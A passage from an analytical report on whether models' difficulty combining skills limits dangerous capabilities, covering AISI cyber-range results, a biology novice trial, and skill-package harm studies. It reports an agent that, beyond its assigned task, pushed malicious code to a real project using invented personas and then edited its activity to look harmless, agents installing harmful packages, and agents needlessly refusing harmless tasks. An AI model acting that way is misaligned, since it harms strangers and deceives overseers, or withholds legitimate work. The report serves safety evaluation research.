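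Training on sequences improved the model's performance on both sequences and single operations, but training on single operations hardly helped with sequences. The difference was larger when sequences mixed insertions with deletions, which required the model to switch skills. A small test of tool use had the same outcome. Training on requests that needed one tool call did not prepare the model well for requests that needed several.

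He and colleagues explain this with a bound on the chance of failing a whole task:

P(failure) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's error rate on the single-step training examples. C is the largest ratio, across all kinds of situation, of how often a situation arises in a whole task to how often it arises in those examples. For a task of 20 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, C is 20 if the training examples cover every situation in the right proportion, so the model fails at most 2% of the time. If one kind of situation makes up only 1% of the training examples but comes up twice in every task, C is at least 200, and the limit rises to 20% or more. In the worst case, all of the model's errors fall in that situation. The model then gets it wrong 10% of the time and faces it twice per task, even though its average error rate on the training examples is still only 0.1%.

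*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical skills, reports a similar result. After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on separate skills but almost always failed problems that needed two of them together. There is at least one exception. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3 4B practiced six separate families of simulation problems, involving, for example, gravity and moving boxes, and could then solve problems that combined them. Practicing skills separately is an unreliable way to teach a model to combine them, but a developer who trains a model only on single skills can't be sure that it won't learn to do so.

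### Combinations that stay hard

Success also depends on a task's structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, then solved 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% with six, counting a puzzle as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. In a separate experiment, they removed the pattern A/B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles, and the model still learned to use them.

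Some patterns remained difficult. The numbers 8, 3, 8 and 3 make 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3), but anyone writing this from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 by something before working out that the bracket equals one third. Park and colleagues call this difficulty a lookahead bottleneck. By contrast, in (6 × 5 − 2)/4 = 7, the complicated part comes first and the division comes after it. The table shows how often the model's answers were correct when it chose each type of division.

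| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two divided by two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three divided by one | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One divided by three | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues' own results give reasons to doubt their description of the bottleneck as a fundamental barrier. The disadvantage of having the complicated part last shrinks from 16 percentage points in the smallest model to one and three in the larger ones. For subtraction, the largest model did slightly better when the complicated part came last. The figures for this model come from its best point in training, before performance declined, so they may overstate its ability. The bottleneck also did not appear with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It therefore seems to come partly from the training method, and a different method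 might remove it. However, the effect extends beyond puzzles. A model that had learned formal theorem proving through reinforcement learning also favored proofs with evenly divided work and avoided those with the complicated part last.

Tasks that split into branches were also hard. He and colleagues had models work out several intermediate results and then merge them. Accuracy soon dropped to nearly zero for the version that had practiced only single operations. The version that had practiced whole tasks did much better, but its accuracy also fell sharply as the problems grew. A model following a chain can mostly work from the latest result, while one merging branches has to find and match results from much earlier.

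In tests by He and colleagues, a model trained on whole tasks kept its advantage when only the structure changed, as with more lopsided search trees or a different rule for connecting points in a graph, although its advantage depended on how difficult the structure was. The model improved only modestly on tasks that needed skills it had not practiced, such as handling points in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem.

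A missing strategy was just as limiting in the scrambled arithmetic of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. Some problems gave the result of a calculation and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. A model that had learned only to work forwards solved 11% of the longer problems of this kind both before and after reinforcement learning. A model that had learned both strategies improved from 27% to 94%, mostly because it learned which one to use. Similarly, practice at combining skills would do little for the stranger with the platform photo if his model couldn't read a timetable.

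### Size as a clock

Nearly all of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and artificial tasks with answers that a program can check. Xu and colleagues came closer to ordinary training by joining existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. They did this because, during reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems, a model with 4 billion parameters soon solved about three quarters of them on every attempt, and training on those no longer improved it. Joining two easy problems makes a harder one without anyone having to write a new problem.

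Researchers trained Qwen3 models of several sizes and averaged their scores over six benchmarks in mathematics and other subjects. After training on ordinary problems, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 28.1%, 31.2% and 37.5%. When the 4-billion model trained on single problems first, then on problems joined in pairs, then in triples, it scored 36.4%, well above the ordinary 8-billion model and close to the 14-billion one. Part of this gain came from having far more problems to practice on. With only pairs and the same number of problems as in ordinary training, the model gained 2.2 points. A few individual scores fell slightly in the larger models.

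The benchmarks mostly contain hard single problems, so they don't measure composition directly. But developers compete on benchmarks like these, and a method that raises the scores will spread even if no one intends to make models better at combining skills.

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs a result that a program can check, such as whether code runs or whether an attack on a simulated network succeeds. Laboratory procedures have no similarly easy test. Model size may therefore remain a better guide to some hazards than to others.

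The training can take little compute. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on four graphics processors, and each reinforcement-learning run by Krishnamurthy and colleagues took two to three hours on one to four processors. At least for simple combinations, an evaluator who tests only the released version of a downloadable model may miss abilities that someone else could add with a few hours of training.

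## Do failures at combining skills hold back tasks known to be dangerous?

Researchers have tested models, or people using them, on separate skills and on longer tasks in two fields where people fear harm, network attacks and work with viruses. Until 2026, most attempts at the longer tasks failed in both fields. Models have since become much better at finishing network attacks, while the main evidence from biology is older and harder to interpret.

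### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures separate hacking skills with "narrow tasks". In each task, a model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. The hardest level is meant for people with at least ten years of experience.

To test whether models can combine such skills, AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must complete a sequence of 32 steps to take control of the whole network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has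 seven steps.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models on these ranges. With up to 10 million tokens per run of The Last Ones, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18.

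A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower make luck a less likely explanation for the improvement as a whole.

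The same models did better on narrow tasks. The table shows their first results on the range alongside AISI's scores for them on expert-level tasks, as reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (2026).

| Model | Expert-level narrow tasks solved | Complete runs of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
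| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 later finished 3 of 10 runs. The contrast is sharper on the six longest narrow tasks, which would each take an expert more than eight hours. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Both models often failed on the range, even with forty times as many tokens.

### What a larger budget buys

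The range results improved with inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task, measured here in tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six steps, or just under two per doubling.

If every step took the same number of tokens, a token budget ten times larger would have been more than enough for Opus 4.6 to finish. We would expect a log-linear trend if the tokens needed for each step grew by a constant factor. For example, if each step took twice as many tokens as the one before, doubling the budget would add one step. The trend for Opus 4.6 corresponds to an increase of about 45% per step. However, a model that sometimes gets stuck, goes off track and eventually recovers could produce a similar curve.

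Buying more tokens takes money but no expertise. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85. If the trend continued beyond the tested range, the model would need nearly 400 times as many tokens to complete all 32 steps on average, at a cost of about $32,000 per run. A criminal group could afford that far more easily than a curious teenager could. Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed all 32 steps without the extra spending in three of ten runs.

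The trend has limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined five models on The Last Ones and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had stopped improving at a low level, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. The later version of Mythos Preview had leveled off close to the top.

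An evaluator who uses a small token budget may therefore conclude that a model can't combine certain skills when it only needs more tokens to do so. This mistake is more serious with newer models, because they benefit more from large budgets. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit on its narrow tasks so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them.

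### A missing skill or a failure to combine?

A model may leave a run unfinished because it lacked the skill for one step, not because it failed to combine skills it had. The narrow tasks can't show which happened, because they are separate exercises and not the 32 steps tested one at a time. In the experiments on two-fact questions, researchers counted a failure to combine only if the model knew both facts, but the range results have no such control.

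Some evidence suggests that missing skills matter. In the best run before Mythos Preview, a model completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's researchers estimated at the time that an expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack. That averages about 16 minutes for each of the first 22 steps and 48 minutes for each of the last ten. Models that stop two thirds of the way through may do so because the remaining steps are harder.

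Progress on the narrow tasks also came partly from new skills. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. Newer models had more of the narrow tasks within reach, especially harder ones, and solved the tasks within their reach more reliably. Both improvements would help on a long chain.

The best evidence for a separate weakness at combining skills comes from models that do equally well on narrow tasks but not on the range. AISI tested two open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than the less capable Sonnet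 4.5 on the range.

AISI says it can't tell whether the models stalled because a step was too difficult or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. It also considers the range results weaker evidence, because it has many narrow tasks but few ranges. Still, two models fell behind in the same way, as we would expect if good scores on separate skills don't guarantee an equally good attack. If the problem is combining skills, further training might fix it.

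Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, has described the same weakness. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. Its later *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that models can now chain individual tasks into full operations. The first report was therefore accurate for models at the time, but a poor guide to what they would later be able to do.

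### A better-protected network

The Last Ones is an easy target by real-world standards. AISI planted the weaknesses that make the attack possible, nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

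In December 2026, AISI reported results on a harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The goal was to take control of the computers in a fictional company's research department. The range has stronger security and no deliberately planted route to that goal. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, according to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

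A model that succeeds only 76% of the time would still succeed in all eleven attempts one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't mean that a model never fails. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be luck.

The models received a goal but no plan. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI observed that they formed and tested hypotheses, built their own tools and "combined what they learned across systems". Unlike in Skill-Mix, the models had to work out which skills they needed. AISI's results don't show whether similar combinations appeared in the training data.

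A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and 73 million tokens, and cost $168. One by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, which is still less than a day of an expert's time would cost in many countries.

The test still left out much of what protects a real company. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' defenses. A configuration error also let the models reach some internal systems without having to break in, so the chain was shorter than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026).

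A defender can make retries riskier, because the first noisy attempt may get the attacker thrown out. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments where one copy of Opus 4.6 attacked a network and another, given a 30-minute head start, defended it. In one scenario, the attacker still won, but needed about 12 hours instead of about 4. In the other, the defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and had completely contained it 16 minutes later. Two scenarios are too few to establish how often a defense works, but they suggest that success on an undefended network overstates what the same model could do against an active defender.

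### Novices in a laboratory

The closest thing to The Last Ones in biology is a randomized trial with people in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to both language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and could repeat each task as often as they liked.

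The five tasks represented parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and counted participants as having completed the core sequence if they succeeded at three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The models had no safety filters that might have blocked their help.

Four people with access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%). On growing cells alone, 68.8% of people with access succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the people with access also succeeded about six days earlier.

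Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices succeed at some task with the internet alone, the best estimate with language models is 14%, but anything from 7% to 26% is plausible. The interval includes no effect, though they estimated an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

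The main result is too uncertain to prove that models don't help novices. If two more people in the group with models had finished, that group would have come out ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the low rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and it would miss a tripling more than a quarter of the time.

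Models also seemed to help in ways the main result didn't show. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Getting further doesn't produce a virus, but some of these people might have finished in a longer trial or with better models.

The trial is weak evidence about combining skills for another reason. Participants did the tasks separately, so a flawed product from one task didn't automatically ruin the next. They also didn't have to obtain the materials or set up a laboratory. Combining everything would have been harder than what the trial measured. The low completion rate came mainly from difficulty with two individual tasks, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

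At least part of that difficulty came from the models' advice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analyzed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, and report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial measured what models could do for novices in the summer of 2025, and its newest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in its last weeks. Better advice would remove one of the obstacles, but novices would still have to do the manual work.

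More recent tests of models working without human novices suggest that the models do have trouble using what they know about laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents records of ordinary drug discovery and genomics work from real laboratories and asked them to decide what to do next. The researchers graded each answer on 20 to 22 criteria taken from what the laboratory had actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of these criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

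When the researchers added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they already knew the relevant biology. They could also read the evidence, so they seem to have failed at combining the two. But there were only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and the researchers work for a company looking for partners in this field. An agent's choice of experiment may also have been reasonable even when it differed from the laboratory's.

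### Is quick feedback the difference?

One possible explanation for the difference between the fields is how long it takes to discover a mistake. On a simulated network, a model usually finds out within seconds whether a password works, and it can try thousands of things in a day. In the biology trial, participants had to wait up to 24 hours to learn whether they had assembled a piece of DNA correctly, and had only 39 sessions in which to act on such results. Slow feedback leaves less room for retries, so the same weakness at combining skills could reduce the chance of success much more.

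This is a hypothesis, and none of these studies was designed to test it by comparing the two fields, but it fits what researchers say about their work. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics and the search for better computer programs, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratory results can also be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, unclear images and contradictory observations. A model that retries after a misleading result may abandon a method that was working.

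McFadyen and colleagues ran the most direct test of feedback, though not on hacking or laboratory tasks. They let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one condition, they told the models whether each answer was right, and in the other, only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, repeated attempts raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. On a benchmark of software repairs, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks, which covered mathematics, medicine and command-line work.

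The weak effect on command-line tasks may not count against the hypothesis. A model can run a command and read the error message in either condition, so a final verdict adds little. But that explanation doesn't apply to the medical questions, where the models had no tools. Feedback probably helps only when a model can think of something better to try.

The biology trial also shows that the speed of feedback can't be the whole explanation. When participants assembled DNA, sequencing gave them a fairly clear result within a day, yet access to models did not improve their success. If a model keeps recommending the wrong materials, faster results would only let a novice make more failed attempts.

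Several other differences, such as training data, could produce the same contrast. The internet has a lot of code, and developers can generate more practice by letting models attack simulated systems, whereas laboratories leave many of their failed experiments unpublished. Reilly and colleagues chose records that models were unlikely to have seen online, so low scores on their benchmark could reflect unfamiliar material as well as weakness at combining skills.

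A lack of manual skill also holds back laboratory tasks. A network attack consists entirely of text and commands, which a model can produce itself, but in a laboratory somebody has to handle the cells without contaminating them. Even a model that combined skills perfectly would not give a novice that manual skill. Both groups in the trial found YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

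The trial also tested people using models, while AISI tested models working alone. A novice may ask the wrong question or fail to notice a bad answer. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture to them. In hacking, an agent can do much more of the work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on request, and that installing it may be one of the remaining obstacles for people without technical skills. If people are the main bottleneck in biology, automated laboratories would matter more than models getting better at combining skills.

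The simplest other explanation for the difference between the hacking and biology results is that the biology trial used older models. No model completed the attack in The Last Ones until April 2026, eight months after the biology trial ended. Hacking tests from the summer of 2025 would also have shown models that did well on some separate skills but never completed the attack. Nobody seems to have published a comparable biology laboratory trial with newer models.

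## Can poor composition itself cause harm?

A model can do harm because it combines things badly, even though in the hacking and laboratory tests a failure to combine skills meant that an attack stopped early or nobody produced a virus. Suppose the woman on the platform asks an AI assistant to turn her photos and train tickets into a travel diary on her public website. The assistant matches the pictures to the tickets and publishes a page from which anyone can learn that she takes the 7:42 every weekday. It combines the actions well enough to finish the job, but it doesn't combine what it knows about public websites, regular habits and strangers well enough to see the danger.

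Let p be the chance that a model completes a harmful combination if nothing stops it, and s the chance that it recognizes the harm in time and stops. The chance of harm is then

p × (1 − s)

In an invented example, a weak model with p = 20% and s = 10% does harm 18% of the time, and a better model with p = 90% and s = 50% does harm 45% of the time. If p and s both reach 95%, the figure falls to about 5%. A model can therefore become more dangerous as it improves, if its ability to act improves faster than its ability to see what its actions add up to.

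### Harmless apart, harmful together

Most of the evidence comes from skill packages, the files of instructions or tools that users add to an agent. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, built 150 cases with two packages each. The first package could only look things up, and the second could change something, such as an access setting, a device or a schedule. All changes happened in a mock environment. A run counted as harmful only if the agent used the second package on the item it had found with the first.

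Nine models each ran every case five times per condition. No runs ended in harm when the agent had no package or only the first, and 1.4% did when it had only the second. When it had both, 33.6% of runs ended in harm if the request only described an ordinary task, and 35.9% did if the request told the agent to use both packages.

The small difference between the last two figures is more informative than the zero for the first package, which could only read and so couldn't change anything. Agents carried out the harmful combination almost as often without directions as with them, so finding the combination was not what limited them.

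The models' results vary widely around the averages. The table includes a second test, in which the agent had to decide whether to install a harmful package after another package had given it a favorable review.

| Model | Harm with both packages (ordinary request) | Harmful installation after a favorable review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 97% |
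| GLM-5.1 | 26% | not tested |
| GLM-5 | 26% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | not tested |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 76% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 92% | not tested |

Stronger models did not do consistently better or worse. GPT-5.5 did far more harm than GPT-5.4, even though it was better at hacking in AISI's tests. A low rate could mean that a model recognized the danger or that it couldn't link the packages. The second explanation is unlikely for the two Claude models and GPT-5.4, because the chain had only two steps and they hardly ever completed it even when the request spelled it out (at most about 4% of runs). They probably refused, as Xie and colleagues suggest, but the rates don't distinguish refusals from failures.

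Whatever held the models back in the first test did not carry over to the second. The five models tested accepted the harmful package in 1.1% of cases on average without a review and in 83.9% with one. Given ordinary requests, Claude Opus 4.5 caused no harm with the paired packages, but it installed the harmful package every time after a favorable review. The second test is a weaker example of harmless parts combining to cause harm, because one of the packages is harmful by itself. Still, it shows that a model's caution about one kind of combination is poor evidence that it will be cautious about another.

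A third test gives weaker support to the claim that combination causes the harm. Ten models had to approve or reject risky requests. They approved 15.7% when the preceding material was unrelated and 34.0% after a package had given advice that fell short of permission. But approvals also rose to 27.0% with just an ordinary description of the task and no earlier package.

None of these figures measures frequency in ordinary use. Xie and colleagues chose cases that could go wrong, and the packages supplied the parts, so an agent had little to plan.

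The number of possible pairs pushes the other way. Xie and colleagues offer a rough formula for the chance that at least one of N possible paths ends in harm, if each does so with average probability r:

1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

An agent with 50 packages has 2,450 ordered pairs. If r is 0.1%, the formula gives 91%. Xie and colleagues present this as an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. The formula also describes exposure to every path, whereas one task would use only a few.

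### Competence without caution

Good instructions can raise p without raising s. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five small models harmless packages and tested the models on matched pairs of harmless and harmful requests. The tasks covered simulated housework, online tools and general computer work. One harmful request was to microwave a phone. Without a package, the agent recognized the hazard and refused. With general instructions for such chores, it again recognized the risk but put the phone in the microwave and switched it on.

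Packages written by experts raised accuracy on harmless requests by 8.7 percentage points and the share of harmful requests on which the agent acted unsafely by 12.7 points. Packages the researchers distilled from agents' own successful runs raised each figure by 10.3 points, taking the unsafe share from about 43% to 53%. Randomly chosen packages left the unsafe share at 43%, so the increase came from instructions that suited the task, not from having packages as such. When the researchers improved the packages using feedback only from harmless tasks, accuracy rose by a further 9.6 points and the unsafe share by 4.9.

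The experiment shows that making an agent more capable does not automatically make it more careful. It is not direct evidence that agents overlook harm that arises only in combination, because the requests were harmful from the start and an agent could have refused them without combining anything.

An agent can also do damage while failing at a harmful task. Zhang and colleagues compared runs on the same 316 harmful requests with and without packages, apparently for one model. Of the 151 runs that were safe without packages, 50 became unsafe with them, while 11 of the 165 unsafe ones became safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so an evaluator who counted only completed harmful tasks would have missed them.

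The same can happen with a harmless request. An agent that moves a company's files to a new server might delete the originals and then fail to restore the copies. If it had been unable to delete the originals, the company would still have its files.

### Stronger models and hidden risks

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSkillRisk*, ran a more realistic test using packages that people had published. They screened 175,891 packages from two public marketplaces, chose 263 risky ones, and paired each with a harmless user request. On close reading, 139 were plainly malicious. The other 124 could be acceptable or harmful depending on the situation. For example, a user asks for a guide based on internal documents, and the package also sends the text to an outside service, which is a leak unless the company has approved the service.

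Liu and colleagues combined each package with a task and the user's files, but not with other packages. When they ran three of the models on the same tasks without any package, the agents did something unsafe in 2.2% to 25.0% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task, for instance by printing sensitive files they didn't need. With the risky packages, the range was 15.8% to 50.0%, and the rate rose by 10 to 35 percentage points for every model on both types of task. So the agents cause some of this harm without the packages, but the packages add a lot.

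The next table compares a weaker and a stronger model from the same company, each pair within the same harness.

| Weaker and stronger model | Unsafe runs, plainly malicious packages | Unsafe runs, risk depends on the situation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and GPT-5.4 | 29.5% and 3.6% | 50.0% and 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.8% and 13.7% | 33.9% and 41.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.8% and 7.2% | 25.8% and 28.2% |

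The stronger models were much better at avoiding plainly malicious packages. When the risk depended on the situation, only GPT-5.4 improved on its weaker counterpart. The small increases for Gemini and Claude could be chance, because each model tried each task once, but neither shows the large improvement seen with plainly malicious packages. An agent can often spot plain malice from the package alone, but to avoid risks that depend on the situation, it has to combine what the package does, what the user wanted and who is allowed to see the files.

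These rates apply when an agent meets a risky package, and such packages may be uncommon. Only about 1% of the packages Liu and colleagues collected still looked risky after automatic screening.

### An attack nobody requested

Agents can also combine ordinary abilities into something harmful without packages that suggest it. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on two of the institute's simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

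In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for the code. A human maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Writing code, reading about people, opening accounts and sending messages are ordinary abilities. The agent combined them against strangers, though AISI had asked it only to solve the challenge.

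The test conditions made this easier. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse for hacking. It didn't tell them to leave real people alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such an instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

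Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but that rate is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do such things elsewhere. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it left behind, so the runs were not independent. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behavior. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, which limits how often this could happen in ordinary use.

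### Permissions, judgment or composition?

One objection is that these harms came from giving the agents too much freedom, not from poor composition. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes the incident as AISI accidentally attacking others while it tested models with their safety filters off. Tighter limits would have helped. When Zhang and colleagues added a program that checked each action before the agent could carry it out, the share of unsafe runs for one model with packages fell from 87% to 44% on the household tasks and from 31% to 7% on the online ones.

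Permissions explain why harm was possible, but they don't explain why only some agents caused it. When Xie and colleagues gave nine models the same packages, the rate of harm ranged from 0% to 92%. In AISI's tests, the other five models had the same open internet access and took no unsanctioned actions, although they had only 44 runs between them.

The other version of the objection is that the agents showed poor judgment. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what happened at AISI "genie behavior". A genie in a story may grant a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted, even if it combines skills well.

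Judgment and composition overlap, however, because judging a combination requires putting facts together. An agent may send confidential documents to an outside service because it doesn't know they are confidential. It may know this, and know that the service is outside the company, but fail to connect the two facts. Or it may connect them and send the documents anyway. Only the second case is the kind of poor composition that the two-fact questions test.

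The tests with marketplace packages help to rule out the third case. Averaged over all 15 pairings of model and harness, the agent gave no sign of recognizing the risk in about 85% of unsafe runs, though it may have recognized some risks without writing so. Liu and colleagues also had agents read safety warnings before using the risky package. Unsafe runs fell from 44% to 22% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 32% to 14% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents could avoid many of these risks once alerted to them, which fits a failure to connect what they knew. But the researchers had based the warnings on the same categories of risk as the test, so the warnings may also have supplied knowledge that the agents lacked. Four agents given the warnings also needlessly blocked or refused an average of 22.5% of tasks with harmless packages.

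The microwaved phone belongs to the third case, because the agent had recognized the risk. The AISI incident probably does too, at least in part. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which it had little reason to do if it saw nothing wrong. But AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the evidence it has analyzed so far is mixed. If the agent thought the maintainers were characters in the exercise, it failed to infer that they were real people from the open internet connection, the public website and the replies it received.

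## Does the weakness shrink the set of dangerous combinations or postpone it?

Being bad at combining skills occasionally makes a model dangerous, but more often it makes a dangerous attempt fail. Models fail more often at tasks that require more skills. However, the number of possible combinations rises with every added skill, and it could rise faster than the success rate falls. A model that combines skills badly could then still carry out a huge number of combinations.

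No published work seems to have estimated this number for dangerous combinations. The estimate below is inferred from the results of Skill-Mix, a test in which models write short texts that show several language skills at once.

### How many combinations are within reach?

A model with N skills has C(N, k) possible sets of k skills. Let hₖ be the share of these sets that are hazardous, and let aₖ be the model's success rate on sets of that size. If the model tries every set once, the expected number of hazardous combinations it completes is

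Σ C(N, k) × hₖ × aₖ

added up over all values of k. Nobody knows hₖ, so the table leaves it out and counts all combinations, harmless or not. It uses the 101 skills of Skill-Mix and GPT-4's rates of full marks, which count the best of three texts.

| Skills per set | Possible sets | GPT-4's success rate | Sets GPT-4 would complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,050 | 94% | about 4,700 |
| 3 | 166,650 | 68% | about 113,000 |
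| 4 | 4.1 million | 52% | 2.1 million |
| 5 | 79 million | 36% | 29 million |
| 6 | 1.27 billion | 29% | 368 million |

GPT-4's success rate with six skills is less than a third of its rate with two, but there are about 250,000 times as many sets of six as sets of two, so it would complete far more of them. Yu and colleagues also multiplied the success rate by the number of sets, and by the number of topics, when they argued that GPT-4 could write combinations it had never seen. In the harshest version of their test, which leaves 84 skills, GPT-4's success rate falls from 95% with two skills to 8% with six, but the number of sets it would complete still rises from about 3,300 to 33 million.

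The weakness shrinks the set in one sense, because a model that never failed would complete all 1.27 billion sets of six. But it doesn't confine the model to small combinations. An evaluator who tested only pairs and triples, because models are worse at larger sets, would miss more than 99.9% of the combinations in the last column.

The number of completed sets can grow even if the success rate drops sharply. There are N − k ways to add a skill to a set of k, and each larger set can arise in k + 1 ways, so the number of possible sets grows by a factor of (N − k)/(k + 1). If hₖ stays constant, the number of hazardous sets within reach therefore grows whenever

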